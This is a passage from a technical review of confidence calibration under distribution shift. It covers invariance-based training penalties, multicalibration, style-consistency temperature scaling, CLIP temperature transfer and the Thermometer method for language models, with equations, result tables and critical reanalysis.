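3. A calibrated classifier needs the same odds for the same score everywhere, so $m_i/v_i$ must be equal in all domains. If it is zero, the classifier must be constant and all weights are zero. Otherwise, rescaling the weights sets it to 1.
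4. Moving everything that concerns the stable features to the right gives one equation per domain, with the same constant $c$ in each:
$$w_{\text{sp}}^{\top}\Sigma_i w_{\text{sp}} - \mu_i^{\top}w_{\text{sp}} = c.$$
5. Each equation states that the vector $(w_{\text{sp}}, -c)$ is at right angles to $(\Sigma_i w_{\text{sp}} - \mu_i,\ 1)$. If $w_{\text{sp}}$ were not zero, general position would make these vectors span the whole space, and only the zero vector is at right angles to everything. Hence $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$.

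With one spurious feature, the argument can be shown on a graph. Each domain is a point, with the feature's variance on the horizontal axis and its mean difference $\mu_i$ on the vertical axis. A classifier can give the feature a non-zero weight and be calibrated in every domain only if all the points lie on a line whose slope is that weight. Two points usually lie on such a line. For example, if the variance and mean difference are both 1 in one domain and both 2 in the other, a classifier with weight 1 on the spurious feature is calibrated in both. A third domain with variance 1 and mean difference −1 lies off that line, so no classifier with a non-zero weight on the feature is calibrated in all three.

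A similar theorem covers linear regression with $d_c$ causal and $d$ spurious features, and requires more than $\max(d_c+2,\ d)$ domains.

These conditions are far from those of a neural network. One of the paper's experiments has four source hospitals, enough under the classification theorem to eliminate a single spurious feature. But the theorem also assumes unlimited data and the same share of positives in every domain, and hospitals differ in how common a disease is. If a finding is nine times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, a patient with it has a 90% chance of being ill at a hospital where half the patients are ill, and a 50% chance at one where a tenth are. A classifier that relied only on this finding would be miscalibrated in at least one of the two hospitals, even though the finding is stable across them. Wald and colleagues regard the theory more as a motivation for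 their methods than as a full justification.

### Two calibrators and a training penalty

The paper tests two calibrators fitted after training and one method that changes the model.

Like a temperature, isotonic regression can be fitted on held-out data pooled from all source domains. It fits a non-decreasing function $z$ that minimises the squared error between $z(f(x))$ and the label, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction, and applies the same $z$ in every domain. Wald and colleagues call this naive calibration.

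Robust isotonic regression uses the same predictions but minimises the squared error in the worst source domain:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\bigr)^2,$$

where $N_e$ is the number of examples in domain $e$. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. But the squared error is high in a domain where the model is often wrong, even if its confidence there is correct. In the example of A and B, the robust fit gives confidence 0.62, exactly right for B and 26 points too low for A. The average per-domain error is still 13 points, as with the pooled temperature. What the method provides is caution. In domain C, where accuracy is 55%, confidence is off by 7 points instead of 20, while in a new domain like A the error doubles.

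CLOvE, short for Calibration Loss Over Environments, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e \mathrm{loss}_e(\theta) + \lambda \sum_e r_e(\theta), \qquad r_e = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,e^{-2.5\,(p_i-p_j)^2}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's confidence on example $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and the inner sum runs over all pairs among the $m$ examples from domain $e$. The exponential gives most weight to pairs with similar confidence. If the model is overconfident at some confidence level, $c_i - p_i$ is negative on average at that level and the products add up to a positive penalty. If it is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel. Because each domain has its own sum, overconfidence in one can't offset underconfidence in another. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the model is calibrated in every source domain.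 The ordinary loss keeps the model from giving the same answer for every example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between that loss and the penalty.

In the larger experiments, Wald and colleagues trained only a small network this way. It had three hidden layers, and they trained it on the embeddings of a finished model, using held-out labelled data.

### The reported gains are in accuracy

WILDS is a collection of datasets with real changes between training and test data. The table gives accuracy for models first trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average loss.

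| Test data | Original model | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW: satellite images from later years, worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17: tumour images from an unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments, average over groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE had the highest accuracy in all three rows. But on models first trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an earlier method for the same problem, it scored 74.0% on the tumour images, against 73.4% for robust isotonic regression, and did slightly worse than both calibrators on CivilComments. The groups in CivilComments, such as comments that mention women or Muslims, also occur in the training data, so these results don't measure performance on new domains.

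These figures do not show that confidence was better calibrated on the unseen data, because a model can become more accurate in a new hospital and still be badly overconfident there. The paper reports ECE only for source domains, so we can't compute the share of the gap closed. It also doesn't include a pooled temperature.

The gains also have explanations other than invariance. On the tumour images, which have two classes, pooled isotonic regression can't change the order of the model's scores, so its gain of 4.6 points must come from moving the cut-off between the classes. CLOvE's new layers learned from labelled data that the original model had not seen, and the tables include no version trained on the same data without the penalty. The original model's accuracy on the unseen hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points over four runs.

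Colored MNIST is a cleaner test because the misleading feature is known. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models using three methods and various settings. Choosing by validation accuracy gave a model that was 85% accurate in the source domains and 11% in the new one, almost the same as the colour-following classifier above. They then chose the model with the lowest average ECE over the source domains among those that met a minimum accuracy. With the minimum below 75%, this raised accuracy in the new domain to 65%, but with a higher minimum, accuracy there dropped sharply. The user must therefore accept losing about ten points of accuracy in the source domains without knowing whether the loss is necessary.

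IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, multiplies the model's output by a scale and penalises any domain in which changing that scale from 1 would lower the loss. If the output is a logit, the scale is $1/T$, so the penalty is zero when $T = 1$ is a stationary point of the loss in every source domain. This gives one equation per domain, the same one that temperature scaling solves, whereas calibration requires a separate equation at every confidence level. In a version of Colored MNIST where the stable feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier that still uses the misleading feature can satisfy IRMv1's equations, but CLOvE rules it out. In the standard version, both methods found nearly invariant models, and IRMv1 found more of them.

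A Delft bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), provides a small independent check. Liu generated 200 synthetic datasets, each with four source domains, four unseen domains and four spurious features. Pooled isotonic regression raised accuracy in the unseen domains by 0.5 to 3.2 points for four of seven types of classifier, and made no significant difference for the other three. (The thesis reports similar gains in a measure of how well scores rank the examples, which is odd because a non-decreasing function can affect ranking only by creating ties.) The evidence for choosing models by source ECE was stronger. Across 400 neural networks on each of three datasets, the correlation with accuracy in unseen domains was −0.64 to −0.84 for average source ECE and only 0.31 to 0.37 for validation accuracy. Liu did not measure calibration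 in the unseen domains either.

### Calibration on many overlapping groups

Source domains are one way to divide up the data, but a hospital's patients also differ in age, sex, smoking and combinations of these. Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration on a whole family of such groups, which may overlap. Each group is described by a function $h(X)$ of the input. It can be 1 for members and 0 for others, or a weight that makes some inputs count more. The predictor $f$ is multicalibrated if, for every $h$ in the family and every prediction $p$,

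$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X)=p\bigr] = 0.$$

Because a weight can make the source data resemble another population, the same condition offers protection against some shifts. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, prove this for the task of estimating the average of $Y$ in a new population from the average prediction there. They assume covariate shift, so with the density ratio $w(x)$ from the Office-Home section,

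$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y - f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\bigr].$$

If $w$ belongs to the family of group functions, the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$, the tolerance within which the predictor meets the condition. Otherwise, the error is at most $\alpha + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}|w(X) - h(X)|$, where $h$ is the closest function in the family. For example, suppose 50% of the source patients and 80% of the new hospital's patients are over 65. Then $w$ is 1.6 for older patients and 0.4 for the rest, and any family that can weight the two age groups separately contains it. The predictor can be fitted without knowing the new hospital's age mix.

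Kim and colleagues use a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, which does not require calibration at each value of $p$. It keeps the average prediction accurate in a new population, much like the accuracy estimates that Yu and colleagues tested, but does not guarantee a low ECE. Under the full condition, the same argument applies at each value of $p$, so calibration also carries over to the new population.

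The fitting procedure, MCBoost, is a calibrator in this report's sense, although it uses the input as well as the model's output:

1. Fit a simple model, called the auditor, that tries to predict the errors $Y - f(X)$ from the inputs.
2. If it finds a pattern larger than the tolerance, move the predictions a small step to reduce it.
3. Repeat until the auditor finds nothing more.

In the main test, Kim and colleagues used one US health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another. Mortality was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target gave an error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary random forest and 0.5 for the multicalibrated forest. The ordinary forest therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the raw source average. Multicalibration helped more within groups, reducing the error in 11 of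 12. The error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8 for people aged 18 to 24, but rose from 0.5 to 2.2 for those over 75.

The choice of auditor matters a great deal. In a second test with artificially strong shifts, a decision-tree auditor worked well when a tree had generated the shift but left considerable errors when a logistic model had generated it. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, found that linear auditors helped little in simulations with non-linear shifts, while trees helped much more. When they hid the variables that defined the groups, no auditor made much difference. Finer groups improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall prediction error, so they recommend stopping the procedure early and using cross-validation to decide when.

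Ye and Li also extend the guarantee to several source domains. For each source domain, the error bound includes a term for how poorly the group functions approximate the density ratio between that domain and the new one, weighted by the domain's share of the data. Adding a source domain therefore helps only if the group functions can express how the new domain differs from it.

### Shifts in the relation between input and label

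The colour in Colored MNIST changes its relation to the label, which no function of the input alone can express. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, therefore allow group functions $h(X,Y)$ that also depend on the label. If the family contains the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x,y)/p_{\text{source}}(x,y)$ for every new domain of interest, a multicalibrated predictor satisfies

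$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le \inf_g R_{\text{new}}(g \circ f) + 2\sqrt{\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the mean squared error and $\alpha$ now limits the squared calibration error. In other words, even the best calibrator of the score fitted on the new domain's own labels could hardly improve the predictions. If the ratios are those of the source domains, the condition is equivalent to invariance across them, which generalises the result of Wald and colleagues to approximate calibration.

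There is a limit to how many such functions the family can include. The true probability $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ always meets the condition for functions of the input alone. But if the family includes $h(X,Y)=Y$, only a perfect predictor of the label can meet it. One therefore has to choose which shifts to guard against, and Wu and colleagues show that guarding against more of them can reduce accuracy.

MC-PseudoLabel changes the model itself. It groups examples by predicted value, fits the labels within each group using estimates of which domain each example came from, and retrains the model on the fitted values, repeating until the model stops improving. In predicting income for unseen occupations, it reduced the root mean squared error from 0.487 to 0.428, compared with 0.455 for CLOvE and 0.332 for a model trained on the target data. On satellite images of unseen countries, the differences were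 within the noise. CLOvE matched MC-PseudoLabel there only when labelled target data were available for choosing settings, because the best $\lambda$ depends on the shift. These results are also for prediction error, not calibration.

### What the guarantees exclude

None of these guarantees covers an arbitrary new domain. The guarantees of Kim and colleagues and of Ye and Li fail if the same input has a different chance of illness in the new hospital, for instance because a new treatment has changed the outcome. The result of Wu and colleagues allows such changes, but only those that the chosen functions can express. Like the density-ratio bound, all three results exclude inputs that never occur in the source data. The theorem of Wald and colleagues extends to domains outside the source data, but it assumes linear classifiers, normal distributions and a fixed share of positives.

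Unlabelled data from the new domain can reveal some of these failures but not all. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) bounds a classifier's error rate in a new domain by two terms, improving on the classical bound, which also includes the classifier's error on the source data. The first term is a form of multiaccuracy error that can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain. The second is the best joint error, the counterpart of $\lambda$ in Yu and colleagues' bound, and estimating it again requires labels from the new domain. Without those labels, no method could distinguish between two hospitals whose patients have identical records but different rates of illness.

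## One temperature meant to hold in every image domain

CLOvE changes a model so that it behaves alike in every source domain. Choi and colleagues pursue a similar aim without changing the model. Their method, consistency-guided temperature scaling, differs from pooling only in how it sets the single temperature used for all images. They choose the temperature using both the usual loss on labelled source images and how much the network's predictions change when an image is given another image's style.

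### Exchanging style and content

The early layers of an image network turn an image into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each of which records where some simple pattern occurs. The mean and standard deviation of each channel mostly reflect the image's overall look, such as whether it is a photograph or a sketch. Write $z_i$ for the feature maps of image $x_i$, and $\mu(z_i)$ and $\sigma(z_i)$ for the means and standard deviations of its channels. Then

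$$z_i = \sigma(z_i)\,c_i + \mu(z_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{z_i - \mu(z_i)}{\sigma(z_i)}.$$

Choi and colleagues treat the pair $s_i = (\mu(z_i), \sigma(z_i))$ as the image's style and the normalised maps $c_i$ as its content. To give image $x_i$ the style of image $x_j$, they replace the means and deviations:

$$z^{(s_j,\,c_i)} = \sigma(z_j)\,c_i + \mu(z_j).$$

The remaining layers then turn these mixed features into logits $f^{(s_j,\,c_i)}$. The method pairs source images of the same class, for example a photographed dog and a sketched one, and makes two comparisons. The style penalty compares the prediction for $x_i$ with the prediction for $x_i$ in the other image's style. The content penalty compares it with the prediction for the other image in the style of $x_i$:

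$$L_{\text{style}} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(f_i/T)\,\|\,p(f^{(s_j,\,c_i)})\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{content}} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(f_i/T)\,\|\,p(f^{(s_i,\,c_j)})\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the softmax, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The temperature minimises the sum of all three losses over $n$ source images:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(-\log p_{y_i}(f_i/T) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}}\bigr).$$

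The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ differ between datasets, and validation images from the source domains determine them.

In a two-class example, suppose the favoured logit exceeds the other by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98, and the margin is 3 in one borrowed style and 0 in another. The style penalty alone is smallest when the rescaled margin equals the average of those two margins, 1.5. That requires a temperature of 2.7 and lowers confidence to 0.82. The formulas leave the mixed prediction at a temperature of 1. If $T$ divided its logits too, both predictions would approach equal probabilities for the two classes as $T$ grew, and the penalty would approach zero. In both versions, inconsistent predictions tend to raise the temperature.

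### Inconsistent predictions and overconfidence

Choi and colleagues motivate the method with an experiment on PACS. They trained a network on three of the four domains and made four predictions for each test image from the remaining domain, one with the image's own style and three with styles from the source domains. They then measured how much the logits varied. To vary the content, they added random noise at five levels, starting from zero, to the normalised maps. In both cases, ECE rose with the variation in the logits. The network was overconfident on the 5% of images with the most variable predictions, compared with the 5% with the least variable.

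Part of this relation may come from the measure itself, since large logits tend to vary more in absolute terms and also produce high confidence. The finding also seems to favour a calibrator that lowers confidence only on inconsistent images over a single temperature, which lowers it on consistent ones too.

### Results against the other calibrators

The retest of multi-domain temperature scaling described earlier was part of a wider comparison. The network and the calibrators used the same three source domains. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, in the new domains.

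| | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 9.83 | 10.47 | 16.93 | 12.55 |
| Pooled temperature | 9.06 | 9.79 | 14.00 | 11.08 |
| Nearest cluster | 8.80 | 9.81 | 13.73 | 10.96 |
| Cluster regression | 8.81 | 10.23 | 13.89 | 11.19 |
| Cluster ensemble | 9.06 | 10.12 | 13.86 | 11.11 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 9.50 | 10.30 | 13.08 | 10.85 |
| Consistency-guided temperature | 4.31 | 4.75 | 12.90 | 6.53 |
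| Target-fitted temperature | 3.60 | 3.05 | 8.69 | 4.74 |
| Share of gap closed by consistency-guided temperature | 87% | 75% | 21% | 72% |

Neither the three cluster methods nor multi-domain temperature scaling did much better than the pooled temperature. All four did worse than the pooled temperature on Office-Home. Multi-domain temperature scaling also did worse on PACS, and two of the cluster methods did worse on Digits-DG. The nearest-cluster method, the steadiest of the four, closed at most 5% of the gap on any dataset. The consistency-guided temperature closed about three quarters of the gap or more on three datasets. On VLCS it beat multi-domain temperature scaling by only 0.18 points, well within the noise.

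It beat the pooled temperature in 13 of the 16 new domains. The three exceptions were domains where the network needed almost no correction.

| New domain | Uncalibrated | Pooled temperature | Consistency-guided temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 1.30% | 1.01% | 8.59% |
| VLCS, Caltech | 2.31% | 5.38% | 11.30% |
| Digits-DG, MNIST | 1.65% | 1.13% | 2.05% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the harm on photographs to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which also consists of photographs. That can't explain the harm on the MNIST digits. A simpler explanation for all three domains is that the temperature suits domains on which the network is overconfident, whereas these three are easy for it.

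In six domains, the consistency-guided temperature even had a lower ECE than the target-fitted one. On PACS sketches, its ECE was 2.38%, compared with 4.07% for the target-fitted temperature. This can happen because the target-fitted temperature minimises NLL, and a different temperature can have a lower ECE. Both methods use one temperature for the whole domain, so the difference does not come from varying it between images.

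### Style information or a higher temperature?

The method outputs a single temperature, so the style information can improve on the pooled temperature only by leading to a better choice of that number. Choi and colleagues tested several alternatives, including an earlier method that perturbs the validation images before fitting an ordinary temperature. The figures are again average ECE in percent.

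| | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled temperature | 9.06 | 9.79 | 14.00 | 11.08 |
| Disturbed images | 9.19 | 6.04 | 15.13 | 7.32 |
| Same-class penalty | 6.27 | 5.25 | 13.70 | 6.96 |
| Style penalty only | 5.09 | 5.51 | 13.10 | 6.82 |
| Content penalty only | 5.47 | 5.36 | 13.19 | 7.13 |
| Both penalties | 4.31 | 4.75 | 12.90 | 6.53 |

The same-class penalty only pushes two images of the same class toward similar confidence, without separating style from content. Yet it achieved about 90% of the full method's gain on Office-Home and Digits-DG, 59% on PACS, and 27% on VLCS, where there was little to gain. The two images can come from different domains, so the penalty still uses differences in style indirectly. Explicitly exchanging channel statistics helped most on PACS, whose domains differ mainly in style.

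The pattern across domains also suggests that the level of the temperature matters most. Disturbing the images makes the network err more often, which should raise the fitted temperature further. On the easy domains, ECE was lowest with the pooled temperature, higher with the consistency-guided one and highest with the one fitted on disturbed images (1.01%, 8.59% and 15.70% on PACS photographs; 5.38%, 11.30% and 18.30% on Caltech). On two hard digit domains, the order was reversed (21.21%, 12.50% and 4.98% on MNIST-M; 16.60%, 9.68% and 4.68% on SVHN). We would expect this if the three methods differed only in how high they set the temperature.

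Roschewitz and colleagues provide separate evidence with their texture images, which numbered about a tenth of the ordinary calibration set. The textures improved calibration under shift, even in medical tasks whose images looked nothing like them, although they contain no information about how a new scanner or hospital will differ. When every calibrator was fitted with the textures, the differences between calibrators were no longer statistically significant. For ensembles of three models, however, the textures often made calibration under shift worse, so lowering confidence isn't always right.

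The ablations don't include the obvious control of multiplying the pooled temperature by a fixed factor chosen on other datasets. Without that control, the style penalty seems to be mainly a reasonable way to decide how much to raise the temperature when the new domain has no labels.

### One temperature for CLIP

For some models, an ordinary temperature may carry over without any such adjustment. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned to match images to their captions from 400 million pairs collected on the web. To classify an image, one writes a short text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog". An image encoder turns the image into an embedding $v$, a text encoder turns each text into an embedding $t_k$, and the logit for class $k$ is their cosine similarity times 100:

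$$z_k = 100\,\frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}.$$

A new list of classes requires only new texts, so the model can be used "zero-shot", with no training on the task. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, fitted one temperature for each of nine CLIP models on ImageNet, then applied these temperatures unchanged to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397 (a collection of scenes). The table shows average ECE for five of the models.

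| Image encoder | Training pairs | Uncalibrated | Temperature from ImageNet | Target-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 400 million | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| ViT-B-16 | 400 million | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
| ViT-L-14 | 2 billion | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 26.56% | 6.18% | 3.31% |

The ImageNet temperature improved calibration for all nine models, by 34% to 89% as much as a target-fitted temperature would have. For the seven models trained on at least 400 million pairs, calibration was within 0.6 to 2.0 points of the target-fitted result, so a more elaborate calibrator would have little left to improve. The best temperature was nearly the same for tasks with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes, but it differed between models, at about 1.55 for one and 1.35 for another.

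In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 35 models that combine images and text, and compared them with classifiers trained on ImageNet. All the models used temperatures fitted on ImageNet images. In tests that included sketches and artistic renditions, average ECE fell to 5% for the image-text models but rose to 15% for the ImageNet classifiers. Both groups had the same source data and test sets, so the difference comes from the models.

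Temperatures also helped on classes they were not fitted on. One fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, lowered ECE on the sketches, and so did one fitted on broad categories such as "bag" when the test used narrower ones such as "backpack". Between 40 and 50 images were enough to fit a temperature, even for tasks with hundreds of classes. Tu and colleagues also fitted temperatures on synthetic images, using one image per class from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On sketches, this cut average ECE from 17% to 7% over four sets of classes, though ECE on a set of animals was still 12%. The remaining error was only weakly related to how much the calibration images differed from the test images, and the similarity of the classes also mattered.

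*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images lowered calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, for CLIP models but not for other models.

### Why CLIP may need less adjustment by domain

One reason is probably that CLIP was trained on a broad range of captioned web images, including sketches, paintings and cartoons, so a style that is new to the calibrator may be familiar to the model. Much of what would be extrapolation for an ImageNet classifier is therefore interpolation for CLIP.

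Another explanation is that zero-shot CLIP has not been fitted to ImageNet's labels, so a temperature fitted on ImageNet reflects how CLIP behaves on unseen tasks. An ImageNet classifier has been trained on images similar to the held-out ImageNet images, so the temperature that suits them is too low for other domains.

The training objective may help too. CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a list using a softmax over image-text similarities, and it learns the scale of those similarities at the same time. Classification is the same task with a different list. *Language as a Label* (2025) offers some support from a small study of everyday postures. A shared temperature worked well for OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, which are trained this way, but left SigLIP, which learns to score each image-text pair separately, comparatively miscalibrated.

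The transfer has limits even without fine-tuning. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* argues that for CLIP and SigLIP, a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails under distribution shift. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), zero-shot CLIP was underconfident on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and did best at a temperature near 0.5, whereas Levine and colleagues' models needed temperatures above 1. The temperature should therefore be fitted separately for each model.

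### What fine-tuning undoes

If CLIP's advantage comes from not being fitted to one task, fine-tuning should weaken it. Prompt tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided the classes of 11 datasets into base classes, used for tuning, and new ones. With the tuning method CoOp, average ECE was as follows.

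| Test classes | Uncalibrated | Temperature fitted on base classes | Temperature fitted on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.95% | 2.57% | 13.05% |
| New | 13.84% | 12.95% | 7.56% |

Tuned models tended to be underconfident on the base classes, which needed a lower temperature, and overconfident on the new ones, which needed a higher temperature, so no single temperature suited both. Wang and colleagues' method raises the temperature when tuning has moved the predicted class's text embedding away from those of the base classes. It cut ECE on new classes to 7.00% without using any images from those classes.

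A temperature seems to transfer better to a new image style than to new classes. Tu and colleagues tuned CLIP on ImageNet with two other methods, MaPLe and PromptSRC, and applied a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images to sketches of the same classes. ECE fell from 3.6% to 0.7% for MaPLe and from 3.2% to 0.7% for PromptSRC. The paper prints the same final values for artistic renditions, so one of the two columns may have been copied by mistake. The tuning method also matters, since MaPLe and PromptSRC both keep new classes much better calibrated than CoOp does.

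Several newer methods use the original CLIP as a reference. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, measure the average absolute difference $d$ between the tuned and original logits of each image, and multiply the tuned logits by

$$\gamma = 1.10\,e^{-15d}.$$

The method lowers an image's confidence more when tuning has moved its logits further. With an optional step that strengthens the larger corrections, average ECE over five tuning methods fell from 5.31% to 4.19% on new classes. In other tests it fell from 4.25% to 3.99% on other datasets and from 4.22% to 3.27% in other image domains. Lv and colleagues left source-fitted calibrators out of the dataset and domain comparisons as not directly applicable, although Tu and colleagues had used a source-fitted temperature this way. Lv and colleagues also retested the remedy based on text embeddings,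 which had lowered average ECE for all seven tuning methods in the original tests. In the retest, it raised ECE on new classes for four of the five tuning methods.

Tuning on a single unlabelled test image can also worsen calibration. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Confidence Gap* that zero-shot CLIP had an average ECE of 4.33% on 11 datasets, ranging from 2.0% to 8.2%. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt to make predictions on altered copies of the test image more certain, raised accuracy by 1.2 points but also raised ECE to 11.30%. Liang and colleagues then chose a temperature for each image so that the tuned model's confidence on those copies matched the original model's. ECE fell to 4.28%, and the gain in accuracy remained.

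When several fine-tuned versions of a model share one list of classes, differences in temperature can change the predicted class as well as the confidence. *MED-DSLC* (2026) describes a system that adapts CLIP separately to several domains and then puts all their classes in one softmax. If one domain's adaptation happened to produce larger logits, images from other domains would be assigned to it. To prevent this, the system learns a separate temperature for each domain.

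## Thermometer: predicting a temperature for an unseen language task

A language model that has only learned to predict text is often well calibrated, but instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns it into a useful assistant, tends to make it overconfident. A temperature fitted on labelled answers could correct this, but people constantly give these models new tasks that have no labelled answers. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) treats each task as a domain and trains a small network on labelled source tasks to predict a new task's temperature from its unlabelled questions.

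### A hidden temperature for each task

Shen and colleagues treat answering a multiple-choice question as next-token prediction. The prompt $x$ contains the question and its lettered options, and the language model's answer is the most probable next token, such as A or B. The model computes its logits from $\phi(x)$, the prompt's last-layer embedding, and gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x, \tau)$ at temperature $\tau$.

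Suppose there are $K$ source tasks, and task $k$ has $N_k$ labelled questions. The statistical model assumes that each task has its own hidden temperature $\tau_k$, drawn from a prior distribution $p(\tau)$, and that the correct answers follow the language model's probabilities at that temperature. The probability of all the correct answers is then

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\int p(\tau_k)\prod_{n=1}^{N_k} p(y_n^k \mid x_n^k, \tau_k)\,d\tau_k.$$

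With labels, one could infer $\tau_k$ from the answers. To do without them in a new task, Thermometer uses a recognition network $\psi_\theta$, which takes a prompt's embedding and outputs a positive number. Each output is the centre of a normal distribution over the task's temperature, with a fixed variance $\varepsilon$. Multiplying these distributions for all the prompts in a task gives another normal distribution:

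$$q(\tau_k) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tau_k \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\psi_\theta\bigl(\phi(x_n^k)\bigr),\ \frac{\varepsilon}{N_k}\right).$$

The mean of the temperature's distribution is the average of the network's outputs, and the distribution narrows with every prompt. For a law exam with 1,533 questions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.0026. This small standard deviation is not evidence that the temperature is right, because the researchers chose the constant $\varepsilon$.

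### From a lower bound to an ordinary loss

The integral is awkward to maximise directly, so Shen and colleagues use variational inference, which maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau_k)}\bigl[\log p(D_k \mid \tau_k)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\tau_k)\,\|\,p(\tau_k)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $D_k$ is the labelled data of task $k$. The expectation is high when the predicted temperatures give the correct answers a high probability. The KL divergence penalises temperatures that are implausible under the prior. Three steps simplify the bound:

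1. The KL divergence equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p]$. The variance of $q$ is fixed, so $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ is a constant and drops out.
2. Because $q$ is so narrow, its mean $\hat\tau_k$ can replace the whole distribution.
3. A weight $\lambda$ sets the influence of the prior.

The result is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\log p(y_n^k \mid x_n^k, \hat\tau_k) + \lambda\log p(\hat\tau_k)\right), \qquad \hat\tau_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\psi_\theta\bigl(\phi(x_n^k)\bigr).$$

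(The published version has a minus sign before the prior, but the derivation and the training algorithm both require a plus.)

Apart from the prior, this loss is the NLL of ordinary temperature scaling, computed at a different temperature for each task. If the network gave the same output for every prompt, the best output would be the pooled temperature. Multi-domain temperature scaling first fits a temperature to each domain and then fits a linear function to those temperatures, but Thermometer does both in one step.

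The prior is a Gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4:

$$p(\tau) \propto \tau^{0.25}e^{-\tau/4}.$$

The prior density over the temperature peaks at 1, which corresponds to assuming that the language model is already calibrated. This assumption is weak, since the density is still 93% of its peak at a temperature of 2 and 55% at 5. The density falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero, which discourages the extreme confidence that very low temperatures produce.

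The derivation corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, but smaller weights worked better. On the main experiment's exam questions, average ECE was 0.101 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.078 at the chosen value of 0.01 and 0.076 at 0.001. With no prior, training became unstable and the resulting networks did poorly.

### What averaging over a task can add

In the earlier example, domain A needs a temperature of 1.0, domain B needs 4.1, and a feature of the input indicates the correct domain 80% of the time. A calibrator that treats every input separately can close 36% of the gap between the pooled and target-fitted temperatures. Thermometer could close almost all of the gap by learning to output almost 0 when the feature indicates A and 5.1 when it indicates B. Over many inputs, these outputs average about 1.0 in A and 4.1 in B.

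Neither output would be sensible for an individual question. A temperature near 0 would give a confidence of almost 1. But the loss depends only on the average, so training doesn't require individual outputs to be sensible.

### The training loop

Training changes only the recognition network and leaves the language model as it is:

1. Run the language model over all source questions once and store the embeddings.
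2. Split the labelled questions of each source task into a training part and a validation part.
3. Pick a source task at random and draw 128 questions from its training part.
4. Average the network's outputs for these 128 prompts to get one temperature.
5. Compute the NLL of the 128 correct answers at that temperature, add the prior's penalty, and adjust the network to lower the total.
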